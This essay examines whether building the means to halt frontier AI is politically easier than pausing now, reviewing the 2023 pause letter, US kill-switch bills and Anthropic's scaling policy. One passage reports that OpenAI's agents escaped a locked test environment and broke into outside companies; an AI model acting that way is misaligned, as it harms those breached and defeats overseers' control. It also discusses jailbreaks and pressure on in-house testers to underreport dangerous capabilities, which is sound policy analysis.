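# Is it politically easier to prepare for an AI halt than to pause AI now?

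## The claim, its terms and how to test it

Since 2023, researchers, legislators and employees of AI companies have proposed many ways to stop or slow the development of advanced AI. Some want development to stop now. Others want governments to acquire the means to stop it and decide later whether to do so, and they often argue that asking for the means will meet less resistance than demanding a pause. That claim is separate from the question of whether a stop would be wise. A person can think a moratorium is bad policy and still expect preparation to be politically easier, which is roughly the position Winter and Bullock (2026) take in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation.

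### Frontier AI, training compute, pause and halt

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make them at very high cost. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The frontier also includes unreleased models. *Summary*, a plain-language digest from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, defines frontier AI as the most advanced models under development. Companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self improvement*), so a rule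 that applies only to products on sale will miss part of the frontier.

Training gives a model its abilities. A company runs huge quantities of data through the model on specialised chips and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which members of Congress introduced in September 2026, generally sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) and lets a new cabinet secretary adjust the number every year. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human abilities across most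 fields, but the bill's definition also includes AI that could destroy or disempower humanity.

Compute also matters because a government can control it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) observe that advanced training needs many chips, that large collections of chips are hard to hide and easy to count, and that only a few firms supply them. They add that this may not last, because better algorithms could reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs and more countries could learn to make the chips. Limits on training also come too late for a dangerous model that already exists, so a government would then have to restrict inference (running the finished model) or post-training (further tuning that can give it new abilities).

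A pause is a stop to some or all frontier AI development that begins now and lasts for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a fixed-term pause, calling on AI companies to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains a conditional pause that would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

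A halt is a stop to frontier AI development whenever it begins, this year or in 2035 or never. Halt preparedness is the work of building the technical, legal and institutional means for a halt, with no commitment to use them. (Usage varies. Barnett and Scher write "Halt" with a capital for a worldwide moratorium that might last decades, and they use "pause" for its first months or years.)

Two arrangements fall between preparing for a halt and pausing now. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated step, such as stopping training, if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. An emergency order legally requires a company to suspend or restrict a model after a government finds that it poses grave danger. Both arrangements allow current work to continue but settle in advance part of what would happen later.

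"Pacing" is the loosest word in the debate. It came into wide use in 2026 to mean deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean moderating when AI above a specified capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction, such as the United States or the whole world. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, call the word vague. Part of its appeal is that it can cover anything from a modest shift of researchers into safety work to a complete stop.

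### Three meanings of "off switch"

People use "off switch" and "kill switch" for devices and powers that differ enormously in reach. A product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator stop a single AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own), such as a customer-service bot that has gone wrong, by blocking the credentials it needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) covers that product alongside a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would not run without a valid licence. Such chips could in principle be used to cut off the computing behind any model. A discussion of the politics needs to separate three meanings.

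Bills and the press usually use "kill switch" to mean the shutdown of one deployed model. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A shutdown of this kind has already happened under a law written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts.

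That order applied to only one company's models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article against the shutdown, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten tries, compared with three of ten for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, released models at about the same time that the article calls comparable, though it concedes that none of this proves parity. A kill switch in this sense can shut down a particular misbehaving model, but it doesn't stop the next training run at the same company or a rival.

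In a national halt, one government stops frontier training within its own territory. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose one in the United States. During its pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Barnett and Scher suggest that a US-only version could be the "minimum viable product" of an off switch, but they list as an open research question whether a president would have the legal power to halt AI development tomorrow. They expect a national halt to work only for a while, because other countries would continue and eventually catch up. How long it works depends on how far ahead the country was when it stopped. The government could use that time to negotiate with its rivals, who might be more willing to believe it because it had stopped first, at some disadvantage to itself.

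A verified international halt is the largest of the three, and it is what MIRI means by an "off switch", the complete means of halting frontier AI on demand across countries. Verification is how each party to an agreement confirms that the others are keeping it. Without it, a government that stopped would have to trust its competitors to stop too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a MIRI proposal, sets out what such a treaty might look like. A country could stay out and keep building, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that universal membership is unnecessary as long as the members control the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

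The shared name makes it easy to miscount supporters. A legislator who votes for a kill switch bill has endorsed the power to turn off a product, which is not the same as supporting an international halt. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that even among lawmakers who want kill switches, it remains unclear who would pull one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

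### The claim and the case against it

The strongest form of the claim is that governments would face much less opposition to building the means for a halt than to an immediate pause, and that they should start with the means because these take years to build anyway. A halt here means stopping frontier training across countries. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, ask for the option first because they see too little political will for a halt itself, and they write that having the capacity "should be uncontroversial". Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told Canadian parliamentarians that building an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development, though he admitted that "branding is hard" (testimony on openparliament.ca).

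Winter and Bullock reach a similar conclusion, although they oppose a treaty ban on frontier development. They describe preparation as "more politically realistic" than such a treaty or a moratorium on data centres. But the preparation they propose is much lighter than MIRI's, and is not an off switch in MIRI's sense. It consists of capable regulators with flexible legal powers and good information, and they say it imposes only negligible burdens on AI companies. Both proposals count as keeping options open, but an argument for the lighter one may not work for MIRI's.

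One reason preparation might be politically easier is that it stops nobody's work today. A pause would immediately hurt identifiable groups, including the companies whose training runs would end and the investors who paid for those runs, and they have the money and lawyers to oppose it. Taxpayers would pay for the kind of preparation Winter and Bullock describe. The total could be large, since Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on getting ready, but each taxpayer would pay only a small share.

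People who disagree about the danger can also sign the same request. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, his commentary on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to slow development but not for a slowdown. Signatories only have to agree that it is time to prepare. They can still think the evidence for acting is too weak, and they don't have to accept any particular account of how AI might go wrong. MIRI's researchers expect the same tools to appeal to people who worry mainly about terrorism, war or mass unemployment.

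The remaining reason is precedent, since governments already prepare for emergencies they hope to avoid. A health ministry can stockpile vaccines without being accused of wanting an epidemic. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI planners could study the circuit breakers that interrupt trading when the stock market falls. Fist and Khan argue that if AI progress turns frightening, voters will demand action, and politicians without a plan may pass something draconian. They cite the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of a badly aimed measure. On this view, even opponents of regulation, such as companies that fear heavy-handed rules, have a reason to want preparation.

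Critics have three replies. First, they say that preparing for a halt takes nearly the same machinery as pausing now. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists chip tracking, data-centre inspections and controls on chip factories among its requirements. Several of its requirements lack even a working prototype, and somebody would have to build and impose them all well before any halt. Second, critics say that opponents will see a pause coming and fight the preparation as hard as they would fight the pause. Third, they argue that support for a measure that imposes no burden yet shows little about what its supporters would do once the burden arrived.

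The first and last of these replies are in tension. If a proposal includes inspectors in data centres and chips that report their location, supporting it requires a substantial sacrifice, and an endorsement from a chip maker or an AI company would be meaningful. If supporting it requires no sacrifice, the proposal probably leaves out such measures. Both replies can be right about the debate as a whole, but they are unlikely to both be right about the same proposal, so we need to examine what each proposal would build.

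### Four questions for each case

The cases run from 2023 to 2026 and all raise the same questions. They are two open letters, pledges by AI companies, four pieces of legislation, one treaty proposal and a dispute over chips.

1. Who endorsed the proposal? Endorsements from people with something to lose, such as AI companies or legislators from a sceptical party, count for more than those of people who already wanted a halt.
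2. Who opposed it, and how hard? A critical post, a lobbying campaign and a presidential veto are all opposition, at very different strengths.
3. How far did it get? A bill can die in committee or become law, and a company can publish a pledge and later withdraw it.
4. What could it have stopped? The answer may be one deployed model, training in one country, training across countries, or nothing.

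The fourth question matters most. Evidence that preparation proposals were politically easier than pauses would support the claim only if some of those proposals could have stopped frontier training. If the popular ones could only switch off a single product, their weakness would explain their popularity just as well as the fact that they were preparation.

Even with all four answers, the nine cases are weaker evidence than an experiment, because they differ in date, sponsor and recent events, any of which can change a proposal's reception. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced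 the AI Kill Switch Act. The employees' letter appeared within about a week of the disclosure. The signers of the 2023 letter had no similar incident to point to, so if the 2026 letter was better received, its softer wording may be only part of the reason.

Sponsors also choose wording they think will pass, so cautious proposals tend to come from people who need to keep allies. Elections can change what will pass. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, so a bill that stalled in the old Congress might fare differently in the next one.

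The closest thing to a fair comparison is probably between the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which were introduced in the same House about nine weeks apart, both after the Hugging Face breach. But the Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party, while Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, introduced the superintelligence ban in the House and Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate. The Kill Switch Act would also let the government shut down systems already in use, whereas the ban would stop the training of new ones.

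## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The best-known demand for an immediate pause is still the open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. It asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. No leading company paused. If preparing for a halt is politically easier than pausing now, the response to this letter should show the political obstacles to a pause.

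### A pause, and a list of things to build

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The companies were to spend the pause writing shared safety rules with outside experts, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". To justify the timing, the letter cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of compute, and argued that this point had come.

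The proposed pause was narrower than many people assumed. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days of the letter, explained that the pause would not affect most AI research or any existing products, and that it could apply to training runs above a compute threshold.

The letter also asked governments to set up several measures alongside the pause: dedicated AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Some of these would also prepare for a halt, since a government can't enforce a moratorium on training runs it can't detect. But the institute combined these measures with the pause, so nobody could sign for one without the other. It also didn't explain how anyone would verify that the companies had stopped.

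The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. Other counts are higher, such as the figure of over 50,000 within two months in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student survey of early signatories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew most of the headlines. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the draft, gave the letter scientific credibility. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began checking new signatories.

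Very few of the real signatories had a frontier training run to pause. Kahn (2023) reported that the heads of two AI companies had signed: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create an image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a smaller laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### Why people refused

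Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not reject a pause in principle. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and said OpenAI was not training a new version of GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that in May he told a Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start training GPT-5 within the next six months. By his account, OpenAI had no plans to do the main thing the letter asked it not to do, so it is hard to attribute his refusal to the six months it would have lost. He may have cared more about the precedent, or about letting outsiders verify what his company was training.

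Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since explained his own refusal more fully. He said a moratorium was no use unless the whole world joined, including China, and asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a long moratorium could make things worse, because chips would keep improving while training was stopped. When it ended, many more people would be able to build dangerous systems, instead of a few leading companies whose heads all knew one another.

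Other critics thought the institute was worried about the wrong danger. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a well-known paper that the letter cites, and its authors published a reply through the research institute DAIR (2023). They agreed with several of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They cared about harms that were already happening: exploited workers, data taken without consent, and power concentrating in a few companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Narayanan granted that the long-term worries were valid but complained, in a remark quoted by Techdirt, that people kept using them to divert attention from present harms.

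DAIR's authors, who criticized the letter, wanted binding transparency rules immediately and were not defending the companies. A softer request to prepare for a halt would probably not have won them over, because it rests on the same fear of powerful future systems that they dismissed. Advocates would still have to persuade them that such systems are a danger worth preparing for.

Some people who shared the fear still disliked the six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a later debate on pausing AI, describes it as a watered-down compromise that the debate's organisers could find nobody to defend. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before their next big training run anyway, so the pause might have stopped nothing. Afterwards the world would be roughly where it started, or worse off for the reason Hassabis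 gave. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and on the companies' conditional pledges, accepts that training even slightly bigger models adds real risk, but warns that campaigning for a pause now might produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Or governments might ban large training runs without restricting better algorithms or more chips, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended.

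Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the most prominent people warning about the frontier AI companies, refused to sign the letter because he thought it was too weak. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he called six months better than nothing and said he respected the people who had signed, but thought they were "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted AI development shut down entirely. The people running the frontier companies thought the letter was too strong.

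### What governments did with it

Six months after the letter, the companies' work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Governments responded with hearings, meetings and promises, but the US, the UK and the EU did not impose a moratorium. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan noted with some unease in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that, by the end of May, 10 Downing Street had invoked the risk of human extinction from AI and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The institute's own tally in September, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), included congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the EU's AI law.

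In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, told a conference in Washington that the coming summit on frontier AI could "create an institutional framework" for safety. He also cautioned that no single summit changes the world, Axios reported. By then Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was calling the British process the best bet for "slowing down" AI, which Axios took as a quiet retreat from the original demand for a pause.

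The White House had persuaded the leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments, which Aguirre called "not nearly up to the task". In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The summit took place at Bletchley Park at the start of November.

The reporting rule resembles the item on the institute's list about tracking very capable systems and large pools of compute. It would have let the federal government learn about a large training run, but gave it no new power to stop one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The letter stopped no training, so part of the list got further than the pause did, though in a weak form and for little more than a year.

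### Was it the pause, or the disbelief?

One explanation for the failure is that the institute asked for a pause, and people with money and careers in AI will fight any pause. Another is that too few influential people believed in the danger in 2023, in which case a gentler request would have failed too.

The best evidence that the call for a pause put potential signers off comes from two months later. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed. They included Altman, Hassabis and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, none of whom had signed the March letter. If they meant it, disbelief in the risk can't explain why they turned down the earlier letter.

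But the May statement asked nobody to do anything. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), a sceptical newsletter column, says the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for the executives, because the statement played up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. Their signatures show that they were willing to admit a danger publicly. They don't show whether the executives would have accepted inspectors and chip tracking in 2023, because the statement proposed neither. Nor is every new name evidence of opposition to the pause. Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous scientist on the May list, was still working for Google in March and was avoiding criticism of any company.

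The argument that the 2023 letter failed because people did not believe in the danger rests largely on what happened in 2026. In September of that year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that slowing down had not made much sense to him in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now called the situation "totally different", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei has an obvious interest in making his earlier position look reasonable. Still, the change followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies, which is roughly what one would expect if a lack of evidence had been the obstacle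 in 2023.

The institute's later campaigning points the same way. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute's website shows 134,015 signatures for that statement, more than four times as many as for the pause letter. A prohibition with no end date is a harsher demand than six months, at least on paper, and it attracted more people. (Signing costs little, and superintelligence is a more distant target than a company's next model.)

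By September 2023 a poll had found that two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, according to Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). It is therefore too simple to say that few people believed in the danger. The doubters who mattered were some prominent researchers, who thought the institute was worrying about the wrong thing, and executives such as Amodei, who thought it was worrying too early.

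Both explanations seem partly right, but the record doesn't show how much each mattered, because nobody asked the same executives in 2023 for the tools without the pause. Many of the objections concerned missing machinery for a pause. Altman wanted to know where it would apply. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Hassabis asked who would do the monitoring. Someone who sincerely objects that nobody could check whether others had paused has a reason to help build the checks. The July 2026 letter, which asked only for the tools, got 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies, by Mowshowitz's count.

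### The organisers' account

The people behind the letter have given slightly different accounts of its purpose. In its March 2023 FAQ, the institute wrote that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and coordinate. Six months later, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, at a time when many feared being called Luddites. Both accounts could be true, since people can hope for something they don't expect, but the letter succeeded only if its goal was the one Tegmark described later.

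Other signatories partly back him up. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Most wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public, and all thought AI was moving too fast. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, and the paper is not peer-reviewed, but it suggests that people may sign a blunt demand while wanting something much milder, and so that endorsements of a pause can be as vague as endorsements of preparation.

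People disagree about whether the publicity helped. Olle Häggström, another signatory, told Analytics India Magazine that putting the risk on the public agenda was a success in itself. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had damaged their standing with the developers whose cooperation they needed.

By the time the six months ended, the institute was asking for something close to halt preparedness. In its September statement, Aguirre said that leaders needed "the technical and legal capability to steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous", and that this capability did not yet exist. The institute also wanted large accumulations of computing power to be registered and the most powerful systems to be licensed. But Tegmark told Albergotti that if politicians listened to voters, there would be safety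 standards, and that these would "cause there to be a pause". A company lawyer could quote him to argue that preparation is a pause in disguise.

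## If-then commitments by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, just as the six months requested in the pause letter ran out, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to stop training models if they became dangerous before it had the safeguards to handle them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Companies that had refused to pause immediately were willing to promise to pause later if necessary, which is what one would expect if preparing for a halt is politically easier than pausing now. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, before its models had clearly met the condition for stopping.

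### From threshold to stop

Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He explained how they work in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), using chemical and biological weapons as his example. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

The company first names a capability that would change its obligations. Karnofsky's example is the ability to help someone with a college education, but no deep expertise, produce and release a catastrophic weapon. A model crosses the threshold if its help would give that person, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent.

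The company then needs to test whether the model can help a novice build the weapon. The ideal experiment would compare novices who try to build it with the model's help to novices who try without it. Running that experiment would be irresponsible. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most companies relied on quick tests that were easier than the real task, such as biology questions. A model that fails an easy test probably can't help with the real task, but a pass tells the company much less about whether it can.

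If a model crosses the threshold, or comes close, the company must prevent determined users from getting the dangerous help out of it, even with "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It must also prevent theft of the weights, since anyone who has them can remove the model's training to refuse. Until the company can do both, it must not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

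The companies' versions differed most on that last step. OpenAI scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It would not release a model that still scored high after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored critical. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. It wrote in its original policy that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Google DeepMind left itself more room, as it would either put work on hold or add protocols, such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level too early.

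According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2023 policy also let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the dangerous thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky had suggested clauses like this because careful companies might otherwise stop while careless ones carried on.

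### The political case for conditions

The organisers of the 2023 online debate on pausing AI found nobody to defend a six-month pause, but the debate did include a defence of a conditional pause. The argument was that most people already accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so they still have to agree only on when a system counts as dangerous. The closer the trigger is to an obvious harm, the less opposition it would provoke. A conditional pause would also come later, so safety researchers would have more capable models to study while it lasted. The main concession was that a condition is hard to fit into a slogan.

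Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, made a similar case that October in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and that companies and governments are "much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than realized present value". He also thought voluntary pledges would make laws easier to pass, because a government knows what to do when 80 percent of an industry has committed to a standard and the rest are going ahead without it. In his view, people campaigning for a pause presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to adopt that condition. Anyone who wanted a permanent stop could ask for conditions that were essentially impossible to meet.

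Karnofsky wanted more than he was asking for. He wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, but he doubted that enough people agreed. Some thought the danger was far away. Others thought it was manageable, or less urgent than staying ahead of other countries. All of them could accept a promise that would take effect only if they turned out to be wrong. To Karnofsky, getting people to agree that a pause needed preparing for at all was probably the most valuable step, and they could revise the triggers later. (He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

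The case for if-then commitments is an early version of the argument for halt preparedness, but the commitments require much less. A company has to write down what it would do, but it doesn't have to let inspectors into its data centres or give a government the power to make it stop. Hubinger and Karnofsky both expected governments to make the commitments compulsory later. In his Carnegie paper, Karnofsky sketched a timetable of one to two years of voluntary pledges, then formal standards and outside audits, and laws perhaps as early as the autumn of 2026.

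### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in France in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment paper reproduces the central terms. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, with input from its home government where appropriate. It would explain how its safeguards would keep risk below those thresholds, and test how close its models were to them. If no safeguards could keep risk below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

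Companies whose heads had declined to sign the pause letter had now agreed to halt if they crossed certain thresholds, and such a halt could last much longer than six months. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds and judge for itself whether it had crossed them. Sixteen companies had promised such a policy by 2025, but Williams and Freund counted twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had one by March 2026.

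Judged by who endorsed it, this is some of the strongest evidence that a future halt is easier to win support for than a pause now. The signatories included companies that were training frontier models and stood to lose from a halt. However, the agreement could have stopped only their own training, and only if they decided to stop it.

### The complaint that pledges displaced laws

Much of the early criticism came from people who wanted stronger measures. Readers who replied to *RSPs are pauses done right* worried that policymakers would think too highly of the pledges. One wanted their promoters to say loudly that voluntary commitments were insufficient and that government intervention would be much better. Another thought the worst outcome was a policy that governments wrongly believed was adequate, because they would at least keep looking for alternatives to an obviously inadequate one.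 The readers also doubted that tests would catch every dangerous ability, including ones nobody had thought of.

They had some grounds for suspicion. A commenter in the same discussion quoted an October 2023 podcast in which Dario Amodei placed Anthropic's policy between two extremes, building as fast as possible and pausing. He said a pause "doesn't make much sense to me either". A politician who heard this could easily have concluded that the sensible people in the industry had already dealt with the problem.

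Hubinger replied that he shared the worry and wanted governments to make such policies mandatory. Karnofsky expected the pledges to become a minimum for regulation if political support was strong, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay from the same period that supports the policies, says that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce risk significantly further, but that governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger.

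Lawmakers adopted some of the pledges. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all involve frontier developers publishing frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic (2026) counts this among its policy's successes. But lawmakers copied the duty to have a framework without the commitment to stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his defence of Anthropic's later changes, Karnofsky writes that no regulation has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice slows the industry, so it is much easier to legislate what companies already do.

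I don't think this proves that the pledges displaced stronger laws. Anthropic blames a political climate that came to favour competitiveness and growth, which could have prevented stronger laws even without the pledges. But if lawmakers mostly copy existing practice, they have little to draw on when no company has ever had to carry out its promise to stop.

### A threshold that Anthropic acted on

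Anthropic's policy did change how the company acted. In May 2025 the company decided it could no longer show convincingly that its newest model was unlikely to help novices build biological weapons. It turned on its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, although it hadn't shown that the risk was high. These safeguards included limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

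Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. Many teams with other priorities had to help, and a public promise gave them a reason to. Anthropic reports that it could do this work on its own and at reasonable cost. So a conditional promise can bind a company, at least when keeping it doesn't require the company to stop developing AI.

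Even then, Anthropic scaled back the promise as the threshold approached. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbreak, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. That is plausible, but the timing was awkward. When news broke that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger ASL-3, a forum post appeared titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

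### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

The next thresholds required much more expensive safeguards. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a completely rewritten policy that dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

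Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had also done less than it had hoped. And some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND has described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

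The new policy presents this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. The company also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

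Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was franker about the pressure inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but the flaw he describes is serious, because the people who ran the test worked for the company that would have to stop if the model failed it.

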